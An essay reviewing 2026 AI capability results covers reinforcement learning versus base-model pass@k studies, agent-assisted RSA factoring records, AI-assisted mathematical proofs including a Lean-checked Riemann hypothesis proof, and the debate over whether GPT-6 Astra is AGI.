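The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up with more attempts and usually overtook them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a base model solved 23.8% with one attempt and the trained version 28.1%. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about 50% and the trained version 42.8%. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more.

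A trained model can score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem but lower with many. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers the other to zero. Its average score with one attempt rises from 10% to 30%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model produce its good solutions more often but narrows the range of solutions it tries. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, which is next-token prediction on selected text, let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

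Another result from the same year supports the same conclusion. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were correct. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Training seems to have strengthened a useful habit the model already had of reasoning in computer code. The same random rewards did little for models from other families, so findings from Qwen, on which much of this research relies, may not generalise.

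Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a correct final answer may be a lucky guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues had themselves read some of the solutions to very hard problems and usually found at least one valid chain of reasoning, so lucky guesses probably explain only part of their result.

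The length of training also matters. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. This is the best evidence of the three that reinforcement learning can extend what a language model can do. But the starting model had already learned from another model's written reasoning, so the study did not compare the trained model with a pure predictor.

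Part of the disagreement is only about how large k, the number of attempts, may be. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with enough attempts any base model would eventually write any proof that fits in its input. For example, if a proof requires 50 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises the chance for each decision to 90%, the model will succeed about once in 200 attempts. The base model could already take every step, but nobody would have obtained the proof from it because it needed so many attempts.

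In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Pre-training thus appears to determine much of what a model can work out inside its forward passes. A long proof needs far more steps than a model can do that way, and reinforcement learning has the most room to help with combining those steps.

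### How the RSA records fell

On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit prime that divides RSA-260, an 862-bit number. It was the largest RSA challenge number factored up to then. A day later, Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used no AI, and supposed that he had tried random primes one by one. Nobody could have found the factor that way, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits.

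Lu published his method on September 9. According to the Slovak summary by kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he used the general number field sieve, a well-known algorithm, in an open-source program called CADO-NFS. The sieve builds on an old trick. To factor N, look for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. Then N divides

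x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y),

and the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is often a proper factor.

The number 1649 can be factored by finding two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by it. Dividing 41² by 1649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference 114 − 80 is 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1649 is 17, so 1649 = 17 × 97.

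For a number as long as RSA-260, most of the work goes into collecting remainders that break up into small primes. Lu's computation found 13.85 billion of them, 8.3 billion of which were distinct. The next step was to find a combination of them that multiplies to a square, which meant solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is a processor that does many calculations in parallel), over three quarters of them spent collecting the remainders. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000. Because many GPUs ran at once, the main computation took only about two weeks.

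Cognition's Devin AI agents helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs. Lu estimated that the practical cost of sieving was about a tenth of the best publicly known level. He stressed that the work involved no new mathematical attack on RSA.

Sixteen days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two primes and says he found them with Claude. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs at a time. The machines were idle, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

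In both cases the model wrote code and the GPUs did the factoring. Yudkowsky's list of products and primes would require the predictor itself to read a product and put the right primes next. Ordinary text gives a predictor almost no incentive to learn factoring, but this did not matter here because the skill the agents needed was programming. The internet has a great deal of source code, explanations of the sieve and advice on programming GPUs, and a predictor can learn from all of this a little at a time. A system that has learned to program well can then factor numbers far larger than any it could factor in a forward pass.

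This is good evidence of what a language model can do with a computer cluster and a skilled engineer. It is weaker evidence about prediction, since developers train their coding models heavily by reinforcement learning. It also provides little evidence about the keys people use today. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the state of the cipher, estimated in December that a 2,048-bit number is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the same algorithm. At Weis's rate, that would take about a trillion GPU-years.

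AI agents have since improved the methods as well as the code. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. This result is closer than Lu's or Weis's to the kind the old argument was about, because someone or something has to devise a method before processors can run it, but the cryptographers' involvement makes it harder to assign credit.

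### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the attempt failed but led to progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

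On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof. He had found it "working with Claude", according to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Written out for people, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

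Within a day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, had certified the proof. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out, they checked that:

- Mathlib's formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis;
- the code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed;
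- the proof is valid according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages.

These checks rule out the usual worry that a model's argument is fluent but wrong. They also make copying an unlikely explanation. No one had a proof to copy, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) observes that the library is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have written.

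But the proof took months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude, according to a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that Torres cites, so it was not the product of one long run of prediction. Alpöge could choose which approaches to pursue and notice when one was going nowhere, and nobody has measured how far Claude would have got with a less knowledgeable partner. The checker, Lean, also mattered because it reports where an argument fails, so an author can fix each fault and go on. Without any checking or repair, a model writing 17 million lines would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance that every line was valid.

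The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the result "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". Critics had used "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together without regard to their meaning. The title is a fair response to anyone who used the phrase to argue that systems built on language models would never do original mathematics. Someone who applied it only to pure next-token predictors can reply that this system also had a checker, further training and a number theorist.

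### Results from a single prompt

OpenAI's results are harder to attribute to human guidance. In October the company released 377 of them, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Kakaes's account in Torres. A person still had to choose the problems, and a single prompt can start a very long chain of thought or a team of agents, but no mathematician guided the argument step by step.

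OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says, roughly, that no efficient method can tell puzzles in which almost all constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. If this is true, then for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard (as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly). Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgment is strong evidence against the criticism, still defensible in early 2026, that AI solutions mostly recombine known techniques.

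Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to turn out to be 2. OpenAI published a faster method in October, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A system that only reproduced the expert opinions in its training text would have favoured 2. But that text also contains valid mathematical steps, and this system followed such steps to a conclusion that contradicts the opinions. Rewarding a model for correct answers trains it to do this.

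Other AI results combine knowledge from separate fields. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. One of OpenAI's models disproved this with a construction whose main ingredients come from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. A predictor trained on the literature of both fields is well placed to find such a connection. After verifying the first proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem when given different amounts of computation to answer it. A success rate is better evidence of a system's ability than one published success, which may have followed any number of failures.

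OpenAI's August collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, includes new lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. In November a research version of Claude went further and proved that VP and VNP are different. Eisele describes these as two algebraic complexity classes, and they are the counterparts of P and NP for computing polynomials. Whether P equals NP is still open, so a fast general method for finding short proofs could in principle exist.

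Judging any of these results is easier if we know what was in the model's input. When OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, rumours were already circulating among mathematicians about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied the allegations, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A proof checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not whether the decisive idea came from the model, its user or a document in its input.

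To find out what next-token prediction contributed, someone would have to give the base model behind one of these proofs, before any post-training, the same problem, tools and amount of computing. If it found a proof after many more attempts, reinforcement learning would have reduced the number of attempts needed to use an existing ability. If it never came close, the later training would have contributed more. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because the laboratories have not released the research models that produced the proofs. The open models in the pass@k studies are much smaller, and their benchmark problems have solutions of only a page or two, so the results may not apply to these proofs.

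Even that experiment would not fully settle the question, because developers now include worked reasoning in pre-training, and some of it comes from earlier models trained with reinforcement learning. A base model trained on such text is trained only to predict, but some of the text it learns to predict is a product of reinforcement learning. The proofs do refute the claim that a system that outputs one token at a time cannot carry a long argument through to a correct and original conclusion.

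### The claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, more cautiously called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). On September 6 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

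OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Axios lists everyday tasks that OpenAI says the model can do, such as laying out a circuit board or drafting a tax return, and adds that its reliability in real use is not yet known.

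Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. The complaint is fair, since Huang's post was only three words long. Forrester agrees that Huang never defined the term, but accuses Marcus of moving the threshold for AGI. Marcus had helped develop the definition based on ten human abilities, then turned to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

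Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. Benchmark scores alone can't show that Astra meets the OpenAI Charter's conditions on autonomy and economically valuable work. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would matter if the definition required competence at every human ability, but the Charter's definition covers only most work, so a few of them would not decide the question.

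The best test of how much depends on the software around the model is ARC-AGI-3, a successor to François Chollet's puzzles in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model:

| Software around the model | What it keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
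| Standard | Notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, shortened when a conversation grows long | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The gap of 37 percentage points comes from memory, since the weights are the same. With the standard software, the model has to reconstruct whatever it left out of its notes, while the adapter lets it continue from its earlier reasoning, which also made the run cheaper. OpenAI quotes only the higher figure in the headline results on its launch page. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems, so whether "the model" passes depends on which system is meant.

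Astra was efficient as well as accurate. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. This is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, of a kind older benchmarks could not provide. However, Astra's prior experience includes far more text than any person could read.

ARC Prize also found that the model solved the environments by writing their mechanics as logical rules in a compact shorthand it invented. ARC Prize describes this as a symbolic world model. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs such models and that neural networks alone will not supply them. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called Astra a genuine advance by several accounts and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models.

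This only partly vindicates him. Astra does use explicit rules, as he said a capable system would have to. But by ARC Prize's description, the model writes those rules as it goes along, in the same stream of tokens as the rest of its reasoning, and nothing in that description requires a separate symbolic component. A language model can apparently make the symbols it needs out of tokens. As with the proofs, it remains an open question whether the model would have learned to do this from prediction alone, or learned it because reinforcement learning rewarded the answers it led to.
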